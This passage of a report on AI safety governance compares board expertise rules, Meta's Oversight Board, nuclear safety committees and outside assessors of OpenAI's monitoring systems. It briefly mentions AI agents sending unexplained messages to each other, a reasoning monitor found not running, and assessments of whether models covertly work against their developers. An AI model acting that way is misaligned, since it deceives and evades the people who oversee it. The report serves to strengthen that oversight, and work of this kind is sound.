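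The shortage is manageable, though, because there are few frontier developers. Six developers with two experts each would need 12 people, whereas S&P 500 companies identified 832 financial experts in 2004. A board could also add a seat for an expert, or give the committee expert staff instead.

Ties to developers are harder to deal with, because Rule 10A-3 would miss some of the most important ones. It presumes that a shareholder who isn't an executive and holds no more than 10% of a company's voting shares does not control it. A former researcher could therefore hold $100 million of shares in a developer worth $2 trillion, a stake of 0.005%, and still count as independent. A professor whose laboratory relies on a developer's free computing might also pass, since the computing may not count as a fee to her. An AI version of the rule should require experts to sell their shares in the developer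 and to disclose grants, free computing and early access to models.

Finally, the other members may defer to the expert. The safe harbour leaves the other members' legal duties unchanged, but a retired lawyer may still not challenge someone who has tested 50 models. A committee can reduce this risk by having every member write down a view before the expert speaks, and by asking the expert what evidence would change their mind. It would be even better to have two experts who disagree in front of the other members.

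Boards may also prefer an expert who is unlikely to challenge them. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 directors of US public companies, 81% rated fit with the board's culture and ways of working as very important in a new member, while 27% said the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. A safety committee may need the opposite priorities, because its expert may have to tell the other directors that a release they all want isn't ready.

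### The cyber-expertise rule that the SEC dropped

In 2022, the SEC proposed a similar requirement for cybersecurity, Item 407(j), which would have made companies disclose any cyber expertise on their boards. It dropped this item from the rules it adopted in July 2023, as IR Impact's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element* (2023) reported. The SEC was persuaded that designing and running a company's defences is mainly managers' work, and that directors with broad experience of risk can often oversee it without being specialists. It also thought investors could make sound decisions without this information, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*.

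NACD had gone further, arguing that the SEC would be guilty of "regulatory overreach" if it influenced who sat on boards, and that expertise should be disclosed at the management level (Inside Cybersecurity). *What's Next for Director Cyber Expertise?* (2023) notes that an SEC official insisted the proposal was not meant to affect board composition. But the jump in financial experts between 2003 and 2004 suggests that it would have had that effect.

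The SEC's argument makes sense for a supermarket, whose directors mainly need to know that competent people are protecting its systems, but it is less convincing for a frontier developer. OpenAI's committee can halt a release itself, so besides checking that management has a sensible process, its members sometimes have to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

Companies added cyber expertise to their boards without the rule. The share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed cyber expertise rose from 15% in 2021 to 27% in 2025, according to *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, 2026), a release from the Conference Board, a business research group. The share with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% to 2.7% over the same period.

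EY's 2026 count was higher. Companies credited 5% of S&P 500 directors with AI experience, and 37% of companies cited it for at least one director, up from 11% in 2022. EY relied on what companies chose to write in shareholder documents, so its count could include both a director who once approved a customer-service chatbot and one who has trained models. Neither count measures how many directors could interpret a dangerous-capability evaluation, and that number is probably much smaller. Boards recognise at least part of the problem, since 71% of directors in PwC's survey said their boards needed stronger AI skills.

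The SEC seems unlikely to require AI experts soon. In July 2026, its chair, Paul Atkins, argued against overly prescriptive disclosure requirements, which he said often produce information that doesn't matter to investors (*Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*). A developer could still voluntarily adopt a definition of an AI expert and apply it to the independent committee it promised under the White House Accord, but it could not give its expert the SEC's safe harbour. If a model caused serious harm, a stockholder might argue that the director designated as the AI expert should have seen the danger before anyone else. Candidates may therefore want to check what the company's insurance covers before they accept the title.

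## Giving the overseer its own staff: Meta's Oversight Board

A committee that recruits a qualified evaluation expert still needs staff to gather evidence, press for answers and check what the company does afterwards. Meta's Oversight Board has had such staff for years. The board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but it doesn't judge whether Meta's AI models are safe. The closest it comes is in cases like *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, in which it decided that Meta should remove a deepfake video from Facebook.

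The board is still a useful comparison for a safety committee because its members also rely on the company for much of their evidence. It has published figures on how often Meta supplied what the board asked for.

### The trust that pays for the board

Meta funds the board through a separate trust, which it set up in 2019 with $130 million. The Oversight Board explained in 2022 that Meta can't take the money back and that the trust can spend it only on the board. The trustees oversee the staff and are responsible for protecting the board's independence, so a Meta executive who disliked a researcher's questions could not simply fire the researcher.

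In July 2022, Meta promised the Oversight Board another $150 million over three years, an average of $50 million a year, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). Accounts of the next commitment differ. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a $30 million contribution that would fund it through 2027, and CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* describes at least $30 million a year for three years. The board also made "targeted budget cuts" in this period.

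In 2026, unnamed sources told the technology newsletter Platformer that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year and had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026) reported that Meta might stop paying after 2028 and that staff expected another round of layoffs. In May, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would keep the board running through 2028. CNA reported that the sum was $13 million, about a quarter of the annual funding Meta promised in 2022, though the trust may also have savings.

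The trust protects money that Meta has already paid, but it doesn't guarantee the next payment. Staff whose jobs depend on that payment have some reason to avoid annoying Meta, even if Meta can't dismiss them.

### Members and staff

The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2022* lists 22 members, including law professors, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark. The board had about 80 full-time staff in London, Washington and San Francisco, nearly four per member. It doesn't appear to have published a headcount since, and the number has probably fallen with the cuts.

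Many of the staff had expertise in free speech and human rights, and together they spoke 40 languages. The board needs language skills in roughly the way a safety committee would need expertise in biology or hacking. In 2022, for example, translation problems delayed the board's decision on an Amharic post about the conflict in Ethiopia. The board also has a data team, which tracks whether Meta follows its recommendations.

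### How the board handled one case

Most cases start with an appeal from a user. The board received nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022 and published 12 decisions. A committee of members narrows a longer list to a shortlist, selects cases from the shortlist, and assigns each one to a panel of five. Shortlisting alone can change the outcome. When the board shortlisted 50 cases in 2022, Meta concluded that its original decision had been wrong in 32 of them.

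In one case, Meta itself asked the board for a ruling. The company had removed an Instagram post of drill music, a style of rap, after a request from London's Metropolitan Police. The board announced the case on June 16, 2022, and received ten public comments.

The board then asked Meta 26 questions. The Oversight Board's *Q4 2022 transparency report* shows that Meta answered 23 and refused to answer three. Meta would not provide data on police requests about drill music and "veiled threats", the share of those requests that led to removals, or copies of the requests it had received from the Metropolitan Police. It also refused to refer the original post to the board.

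The board therefore made a freedom of information request to the police, which produced new details about how officers ask social media companies to remove posts. Having staff helped the board look for evidence elsewhere, whereas a part-time member working alone might have stopped when Meta refused.

A panel normally considers information from the user, Meta, outside experts and the public. The transparency report doesn't name the experts in the drill case, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed. The panel decided that Meta should not have removed the post. A majority of the whole board must approve a decision before it is published, and Meta must carry it out within seven days unless doing so would break the law.

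The decision came out on November 22, 159 days after the announcement, though the board's report gives the figure as 119. Waiting for the police to reply caused some of the delay.

While working on this case and another review, the board noticed that Meta had not told some eligible users they could appeal to the board. Meta said in January 2023 that it would fix this. Staff who see many cases can spot a pattern that a panel looking at a single post would probably miss.

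### How many questions Meta answered

| Review | Questions | Answered in full | Answered in part | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reported in October 2021 | 156 | 130 (83%) | 12 | 14 |
| All decisions and policy opinions published in 2022 | 356 | 306 (86%) | 37 | 13 |
| UK drill music (part of the 2022 total) | 26 | 23 (88%) | 0 | 3 |
| Opinion on cross-check (part of the 2022 total) | 74 | 58 (78%) | 11 | 5 |

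The October 2021 figures come from The National (2021). The board thought Meta gave more comprehensive answers in 2022 than in 2021 and explained its refusals more often.

Meta sometimes withheld information for security reasons, as it did when the board asked for its assessment of the company's effects on human rights in India, in a case about a video of sexual harassment there. In a Nigerian case, Meta could not give the percentage of user reports from sub-Saharan Africa that it closed without review. An overseer should treat the two cases differently, because it could ask to read a secret assessment under restrictions, but a company that can't produce a basic figure may not be measuring the problem at all.

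The 86% of questions that Meta answered may matter less than the other 14%. In the drill case, all three refusals concerned the police requests that made the case important. A company can also answer a narrow question fully but omit a fact that would have changed the decision.

The board can't always publish what it learns, because Meta gives it some information in confidence. In 2022, negotiations over what the board could include in its decisions sometimes delayed publication. More decisions needed an extension that year than met the 90-day target.

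The annual reports for 2023 and 2024 leave out the total number of questions, so it is difficult to tell whether Meta became more or less open after 2022.

### Cross-check

The board's most serious dispute over information concerned cross-check, a system that treated posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users differently. When Facebook (now Meta) asked the board in January 2021 to review its ban of Donald Trump, the company didn't mention cross-check, although Trump was the sort of user the system covered.

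Facebook mentioned the system only after the board asked a direct question, and even then gave limited detail, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook Is Rebuked by Oversight Board Over Transparency*. Public disclosures later in 2021 showed how much the board had missed. Time reported that in October the board said Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" and had sometimes failed to provide relevant information. Facebook promised to explain itself more clearly.

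Three months later, the board was still dissatisfied. Co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt said Meta had not explained how famous people got protection that other users didn't, according to The Star's *Meta oversight board left waiting for answers on celebrity rules* (2022).

The board's full review took until December 2022. It had some trouble getting information but thought Meta ultimately disclosed a significant amount. The board found cross-check flawed in key areas and made 32 recommendations. One was to review posts important to human rights in a separate queue, so that they didn't compete with posts by Meta's business partners for reviewers' time. Meta committed to giving journalists and human rights defenders more protection against wrongful removals.

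Meta also agreed to tell the board about the wider context of a case. By late 2022, it was sharing more technical detail about how it handles difficult posts and deals with police.

The board had staff and could ask unlimited questions, but it couldn't ask for details of a system it didn't know about. OpenAI's committee could have missed the gap in agent monitoring for the same reason. A duty to volunteer relevant context reduces this risk, though managers still decide what is relevant. A signed statement from them that they have left out nothing that could change the decision would help.

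### Checking what Meta did afterwards

By the time of its 2024 annual report, the board had made 317 recommendations. They aren't binding, but Meta has to respond publicly, normally within 60 days. As of August 2025, published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 of them and partly implemented 47. Meta described another 47 as finished or as work it was already doing, but had published no proof. Counting those would have raised the board's total of fully or partly implemented recommendations by 44%.

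The board needs data to do its own checks. In late 2021 and early 2022, it spent eight months trying to get access to CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking posts, and succeeded only after complaining to Meta's leadership. Meta later hired a data scientist to help confirm that it had followed the board's recommendations. A committee of board members now uses public and internal Meta data for this, according to the board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*.

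The data team can do some checks without Meta's help. After Meta relaxed its rules on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the team searched the Meta Content Library, a research database, and found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word had risen by 19.5%.

Other figures come from Meta and are harder to interpret. Meta reported that a change to its detection of posts about breast cancer had sent 2,500 more posts to human reviewers in 30 days instead of removing them automatically. The board welcomed this but admitted that the number was hard to put in context without a total. The change was a great success if 3,000 such posts appeared that month, but it made little difference if there were a million.

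Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board* also says Meta is not always forthcoming with the data the board needs. Just Security's *The Oversight Board Needs Access to Facebook's Algorithms to Do its Job* argues that Meta should let the board examine its algorithms, with protections for confidential information. An AI committee would have the same problem if it ordered a new safeguard and had only management's assurance that the safeguard worked.

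### Where the comparison breaks down

All five members of a board panel can look at the post they have to judge, though they may disagree about what it means. Nobody can tell how likely a model is to help with a cyber attack just by looking at it, so a safety committee has to infer this from tests. Its staff therefore need to be able to design and rerun tests as well as research a question.

Decisions about posts can also wait longer than decisions about model releases, although a harmful post may keep doing damage in the meantime. The board's normal 90-day target is about three times as long as OpenAI took to release Astra after its first warning of a Critical rating. The board can move faster in urgent cases. In 2023, it decided two about the Israel-Hamas conflict 12 days after announcing them, according to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). But these cases concerned individual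 posts, which take much less evidence to judge than a whole model.

The board's work on Community Notes is closer to a release review. Community Notes lets users add context to misleading posts. Meta wanted to expand it beyond the United States and asked the board for advice in November 2025. The board replied in March 2026, setting out when Meta should delay the launch or exclude a country, for example during armed conflict, but it didn't tell Meta to stop. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, notes that Meta had only "limited data" from its American trial. The board therefore had to advise on a product before anyone had good evidence of how it would work elsewhere, a familiar problem in AI safety.

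Meta chose to ask for that advice. In April 2025, the board criticised Meta for hastily ending its fact-checking programme in the United States, a change Meta had already announced in January. In 2022, Meta withdrew a request for guidance on posts about the war in Ukraine, citing security. A safety committee shouldn't have to wait to be asked, so its charter could require a review of every model that meets a set condition, such as a High rating for cyber attack.

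An AI committee may also have fewer other sources of information if the company refuses a request. The Oversight Board can study public posts or ask the police for their records, but outsiders usually can't get transcripts of tests on an unreleased model without the developer's permission. A critic quoted in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) said that effective oversight of Meta would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster". The same could easily be true of oversight at a frontier developer, where the committee has less time and the evidence is more technical.

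### What an AI committee could copy

The Oversight Board's use of a separate employer is worth copying, since analysts who work for a trust or foundation can criticise managers more freely than staff on loan from the company, such as those OpenAI must provide to its Foundation. Separately employed analysts will know less about the company's systems, so they also need a written right to question its engineers and use its data. Meta's *Data Policy for the Oversight Board's data processing activities* describes even the Board as a "service provider" to Meta when it handles user appeals.

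Multi-year funding is also a good idea, but Meta's recent cuts show that the agreement should cover renewals. A developer could pay five years of costs into a trust and promise to top it back up to that level every year. If the developer stopped paying, the staff could keep working for five years, and the missed payment would be an early public warning. The agreement should also tie the amount to a measure of workload, such as the number of models the committee reviews. Otherwise the committee could fall behind even if the developer paid on time.

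The log of questions would be the easiest feature to copy. Staff could record what they asked, when they needed the answer, when it arrived, and the reason for any refusal. The committee, not management, should decide whether an answer was complete. If a question's wording would reveal something dangerous, the public version could omit the wording but still count the question.

Zico Kolter testified that his committee's requests for more data had often delayed OpenAI's models. A public log would show which models were delayed, for how long, and whether the committee got the data.

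## How nuclear plants staff their safety review committees

Nuclear plant operators have less choice over what their safety reviewers see than Meta had over whether to consult its Oversight Board about Community Notes. In Britain, a plant's licence requires the operator to take certain matters to a safety committee, and US licences have contained similar requirements.

### Three bodies with similar names

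A US nuclear plant's own managers are usually the first to review a proposed change. At Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, they sat on the Station Review Board, which advised the plant manager. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licence terms (NRC, 1988) put eight managers on the board, including the assistant plant managers for operations and maintenance, and required it to meet at least once a month with a quorum of five. A later licence document (NRC, 1998) called for at least six site managers from fields such as engineering, radiation protection and quality assurance. These managers knew the plant well but often had to review their own departments' work, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in much the same position.

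The operator also has an independent committee that reviews safety from outside the plant's chain of command. At Davis-Besse, this was the Company Nuclear Review Board. Under the plant's NRC licence terms, when the on-site board investigated a breach of the plant's technical rules, it had to send its report to both a vice president and the chair of the independent board. The closest equivalent at OpenAI is the Safety and Security Committee.

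The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a government body that Congress created by law, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms, according to the NRC's *Charter for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The committee reports on the safety studies and licence applications that the NRC refers to it. Under a regulation published by FindLaw, it also advises on reactor hazards and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate.

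An applicant must file its safety analysis with the NRC to get a licence, so the advisory committee can work from the same application as the regulator. The committee also has its own staff, led by an executive director. They provide technical and administrative support, handle the appointment of consultants and maintain a document system. NRC's *ACRS Member Guidance* (2024) advises subcommittee chairs to have these staff make inquiries with the NRC's staff before a meeting.

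The NRC can recruit committee members for the reactor designs it expects to review. When a seat fell vacant in 2026, it looked for someone who knew about reactor cores and newer coolants such as gas and liquid metals, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust*. Politics also affects the committee's work. PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Nuclear Plant Safety Review Sessions* reports that a presidential order of May 2025 limited the committee to the minimum the law requires and told it to review only "truly novel and noteworthy" issues.

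### What US operators' committees had to review

A US nuclear plant's technical specifications are the part of its licence that sets operating limits and some management rules. According to the NRC (1994), the specifications for Millstone 3, a reactor in Connecticut, required an independent Nuclear Review Board to review a long list of matters. The list included breaches of rules that affected nuclear safety, abnormal equipment behaviour, signs of an unexpected design fault, and every event that the operator had to report to the government.

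The board also had to review changes that plant staff had judged to raise no new safety question. This rule is useful because managers who fail to report a problem have usually decided that it is minor. They rarely hide one they recognise as serious. The board also received the on-site committee's minutes, so its members could see what the managers had discussed before agreeing.

At least once a year, auditors working under the Millstone board had to check whether the plant followed its licence and whether its staff were properly trained and qualified. At least every six months, they had to check whether earlier repairs and corrections had worked. The board could also have them examine any other subject it thought appropriate.

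Many plants had similar membership rules for their safety review committees. Together, members had to cover plant operations, nuclear engineering, chemistry, metallurgy, instruments and controls, radiation safety, mechanical and electrical engineering, and quality assurance. Each member usually needed about five years of professional experience in their field. After a plant's first year, the committee met at least twice a year. People responsible for running the plant could make up only a minority of the quorum, and the committee could use consultants. NRC's *Amendment to Facility Operating License* (1992) lists separate rules for Davis-Besse's independent board on composition, consultants, quorum, audits, authority and records.

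Much of this practice came from the industry's own standards. The American Nuclear Society began work on one of them in 1969, before there were formal quality assurance requirements for running a plant, according to the foreword to its *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012). The regulator, the NRC, later built on that work in *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1978), which describes a method NRC staff would accept for meeting the federal rules. AI developers could similarly agree on a standard for their safety committees before any government requires one.

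US operators have since tried to loosen the requirement. The Nuclear Energy Institute, their trade association, has a plan to remove the independent committee from plants' formal licensing requirements and keep only what an industry body's objectives call for. NEI's *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee* presents this as a way to plan and target the committee's work better. The change may well do that, but it would also make the committee easier for a company to neglect, because the licence would no longer require it.

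Members of these committees tend to have spent their careers in the industry. According to Holtec International, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, one member of the plant's Nuclear Safety Review Board was vice president of Three Mile Island for four years. Before that, he or she held jobs at another plant, including plant manager and maintenance director. No AI committee could recruit someone with comparable experience of frontier models, because the models haven't existed for long enough.

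### Britain's licence condition 13

In Britain, the operator of every licensed nuclear site must appoint a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including one or more who are independent of its operation. At least five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reproduces this rule in a guide for inspectors, updated in March 2026. Internal members can send deputies, but ONR says that deputies shouldn't count towards the five.

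Condition 13 requires the members' qualifications, jobs and experience, "taken as a whole", to enable the committee to advise with authority on anything likely to come before it. The US financial expert rule, by contrast, requires one person to have every attribute on its list. Condition 13 sets no minimum years of experience, but a British operator must send each new member's details to ONR, which can have the person removed. ONR also expects the mix of members to change as a plant moves from design to operation and then to decommissioning.

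The test of independence is strict. Members aren't independent if they benefit, or are likely to benefit, from the operator in any way apart from the committee fee. Employees, directors and contractors all fail, and a professor whose laboratory relied on an AI developer's free computing presumably would too. But the rule on how many members must be independent is weak. Four of the five people at a British meeting can work for the operator, and ONR relies on its inspectors to judge whether the balance is right.

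The operator must keep a schedule of what will go to the committee, and the committee reviews that schedule. The committee receives papers either for advice or for information. They should include safety cases, which are the operator's arguments that an activity is safe, and the most significant proposed changes to the plant. ONR also wants the committee to consider broader matters such as staffing cuts, outsourcing and safety culture, and can add to the list.

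The committee only advises. ONR doesn't want operators to ask the committee to approve anything, since that could undermine its role as an adviser. The operator can reject its advice, but must first tell ONR and explain why. The operator must also send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. ONR counts a point as advice only if ignoring it could significantly affect safety or lead to a breach of the licence. If an operator treated an awkward warning as a lesser comment, ONR would still see it in the minutes.

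OpenAI's committee can halt a release, which seems a much stronger power than giving advice. However, no regulator automatically receives its minutes or learns when managers reject its advice. Without that oversight, managers could easily ignore an AI committee that could only advise. The power to approve or stop a release is a sensible substitute for the oversight, even though it makes the members partly responsible for the decisions they review.

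Operators can also prepare a procedure for handling urgent safety proposals, but ONR must approve the procedure in advance. As many committee members as practicable, including an independent one if possible, give advice quickly, and a full meeting considers the matter as soon as it can. The operator may not use the procedure for commercial convenience. An AI company could copy this distinction. It might consult three committee members by phone before restarting a failed monitor, but it would have to wait for a full meeting before bringing forward a release in response to a competitor's launch.

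Condition 13 gives members no explicit right to search records or visit the plant. ONR says the committee should not be responsible for checking the operator's technical work. Britain's operators also have independent oversight teams. *Independent Oversight* (2025), from the Safety Directors' Forum, sets out good practice for these teams. A part-time AI committee would need support from a similar team.

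### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

The cooling water in Davis-Besse's reactor contained boric acid, which helps to control the reactor. Some of the nozzles that pass through the reactor's steel lid cracked and leaked. According to an NRC fact sheet, the water evaporated and left the acid behind, and the acid ate into the steel. On March 5, 2002, the operator found a cavity about the size of a pineapple in the lid. The US government's audit office, GAO (2004), called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

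The operator's investigators blamed poor inspection of the head, which they concluded had prevented staff from detecting the leak early (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002, *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*). An NRC task force found that the damage was preventable. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Department of Energy summary, the task force blamed the operator for failing to ensure that safety problems got enough attention, and the regulator for failing to put together information that it had or could have obtained.

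The task force's main purpose was to examine the regulator, and it made 51 recommendations to the NRC, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. At a meeting with the regulator that August, the operator's chief operating officer, Lew Myers, said that an outside expert had assessed the Company Nuclear Review Board at his request and that he expected to change the board (NRC 2002, transcript).

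Although the board met regularly, Myers described a weakness: the company typically didn't bring members to the plant while staff were doing work such as boric acid inspections. He thought most other operators probably didn't either. Staff did this work during refuelling shutdowns, when, as Myers put it, "you're too busy". An independent reviewer could have watched the inspection of the reactor head during such a shutdown.

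Other reviews were no more effective. In 1999, the company's quality assurance staff warned that the plant was poor at finding the causes of its problems and that many kept coming back. Myers said the senior team "didn't do much with that". In 2000, quality assurance staff reported that workers had cleaned the head thoroughly. Myers thought it was obvious that the person responsible "never really went down at the head".

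The plant had also once had an independent safety engineering group. Before one refuelling shutdown, managers asked the group whether they could delay altering the structure around the head, a change that would have made the head easier to inspect and clean. A company investigator said the group's members seemed uneasy and asked whether the work could be done sooner, but then agreed to the delay. The NRC official chairing the meeting said that even this group had a "production focus".

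Myers had some reason to be harsh. The company had created his job after the discovery and needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, so showing that he understood his predecessors' mistakes helped him. But his account fits the other evidence. Plant staff thought this kind of leak was unlikely, especially at a fairly new plant, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC accused the company of "complete denial".

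A better-qualified board probably would not have found the corrosion by reading its papers. A metallurgist who read in 2000 that the reactor head was clean would have had no reason to suspect that acid was eating through it. She would have had to see the head, or at least recent photographs, or ask who had looked at it.

Direct evidence isn't always enough. In 2000, according to GAO, an NRC inspector stationed at the plant saw a photograph of the head, yet nobody found the cavity for about two more years. The safety engineers did have doubts, but they gave in. A committee therefore needs good information, someone who can recognise what it means, and members who will resist a delay that the managers want.

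One of the two people who assessed management and decisions for the company's inquiry was John B. Martin, a member of the company's own nuclear review board, according to *Root Cause Analysis Report* by Loehlein, Ackerman and colleagues. The other came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The inquiry therefore had a conflict of interest similar to the one OpenAI's committee had when it oversaw the Hugging Face investigation.

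The company then formed a panel of outside experts, and Myers promised not to recommend a restart until its members were comfortable. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004 and proposed a fine of more than $5 million the following year, according to an NRC notice. The regulator was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had fixed its organisational problems.

### What an AI committee can copy

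Nuclear reviewers have big advantages over overseers of AI models. They know that boric acid corrodes steel, and engineers can measure how much metal is left and compare it with a design limit. No similar calculation shows how close a model is to helping someone make a weapon. A reactor also changes slowly, and its reviewers can learn from decades of experience at similar plants, but this experience helps less with rare problems. Only two comparable cases of corrosion had occurred before Davis-Besse, both in 1987, and the damage still surprised the industry.

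Defining competence for the whole group doesn't depend on settled physics. Judging by their public careers, the members of OpenAI's committee don't cover biology, and Anthropic's safety and risk committee has no obvious specialist in hacking. Testing the group's combined expertise would make such gaps easy to see, and a company could fill them with new members or consultants.

A British nuclear safety committee needs only five members for a quorum, so it can meet without the one specialist who understands the paper under review. An AI committee should have a stricter rule that stops it from deciding on a biological risk, for example, unless its biology expert has read the evidence and is taking part.

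The duty to submit listed matters also carries over well. The table adapts part of the Millstone list.

| Nuclear committee reviews | An AI committee could review |
|---|---|
| Changes that staff judged to raise no new safety question | Decisions that an updated model needs no new dangerous-capability tests |
| Experiments that do raise a new safety question | Tests that remove safeguards or let agents use the internet |
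| Breaches of the licence or internal rules | Breaches of the safety framework or the limits of a test |
| Equipment behaving abnormally | Agents behaving in ways that staff can't explain |
| The on-site committee's minutes | The internal safety group's minutes and recommendations |
| Results of earlier corrections, at least every six months | Evidence that promised safeguards are working |

Such a list could have changed what OpenAI's committee heard in 2026. A rule about unexplained behaviour could have covered the messages between agents that a team noticed in May, but a rule limited to serious incidents would not have. The list would also have included the decision in June to let a suspicious test continue.

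A long list could overwhelm the committee with minor reports, especially if agents misbehave often. The British practice of separating papers for advice from papers for information would help. Managers could send a weekly table of minor incidents for information, and ask for advice only on new kinds of behaviour or on decisions to continue a test. The committee should be able to move items between the two groups.

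Direct inspection may be the most valuable practice to copy, and Davis-Besse shows when to do it. Committee members should visit while staff are running the riskiest tests, even though staff least want visitors then. Members don't have to run the tests themselves. A member who sat with the engineers during OpenAI's cyber evaluations in July 2026 and asked to see the reasoning monitor's live output could have discovered that the monitor wasn't running.

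## Using outside assessors to inform the overseers

A committee member can spend a day with the engineers who run a test, but checking a monitoring system thoroughly takes weeks. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, checked OpenAI's system from July 21 to August 11, 2026. They could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

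OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not reveal what OpenAI had removed. A member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) who saw only the summary would have known little more than an outsider. But OpenAI already had the full report, so a member who knew about it could have obtained it by asking.

Outside assessors can supply the time and skill that a board committee lacks. But they may in effect be working for management if managers chose them, wrote the question and edited the answer. A committee needs to know who appoints the assessor, sets the scope, pays, receives the first draft and may cut the text. For a listed company's accounts, the audit committee appoints the outside auditor and sets its pay. Anthropic and OpenAI choose the assessors of their own models, and experts see this as a threat to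 independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### Six days on site after the Hugging Face attack

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That is at most 18 person-days of work.

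They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the researchers themselves described these problems.

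A committee that received the report could reasonably rely on anything the researchers had checked themselves. It would have less reason to believe they had found everything important, since an agent might have missed something. OpenAI had said the SSC would oversee the investigation, so the committee was well placed to ask for more days on site and a list of the findings that a person had checked.

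Outside assessors also depend on individual employees. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation, and OpenAI dismissed him in October. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their open letter that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, employees may now decide it is safer to tell assessors less. Clear written rules on what staff may share, which the letter asked for, would help.

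### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will open to it | An important limit |
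|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of training runs, monitoring systems | OpenAI selects the employees it may talk to |
| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training | Internal models and systems | The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
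| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | It covers one run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety documents | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce has six weeks. Apollo will assess four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Assessing specific claims suits a committee well, because members can ask for a verdict on each claim and what evidence would have changed it.

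METR can set its own priorities within its chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR proposed that assessors examining unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. It had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but have yet to settle its scope.

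TheZvi, who quotes the terms at length, points out that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the largest gap for a board, since directors are responsible for making sure managers follow the company's rules. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It may come closer to testing this, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

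OpenAI also has some control over who takes part. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI makes the choice, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A manager could leave a worried engineer off the list without meaning to hide anything, just because the engineer seems too busy.

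Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in October. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could delay a warning. The committee should make sure members can hear what the engineer said while OpenAI is still deciding whether to confirm it.

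OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its two public reports. It has agreed not to do either just because a finding is unfavourable. If the two sides disagree over a redaction, Apollo can tell readers how the missing text affects its conclusions, but readers can't check this themselves. A board committee could settle the disagreement better, because its members could read the disputed passage.

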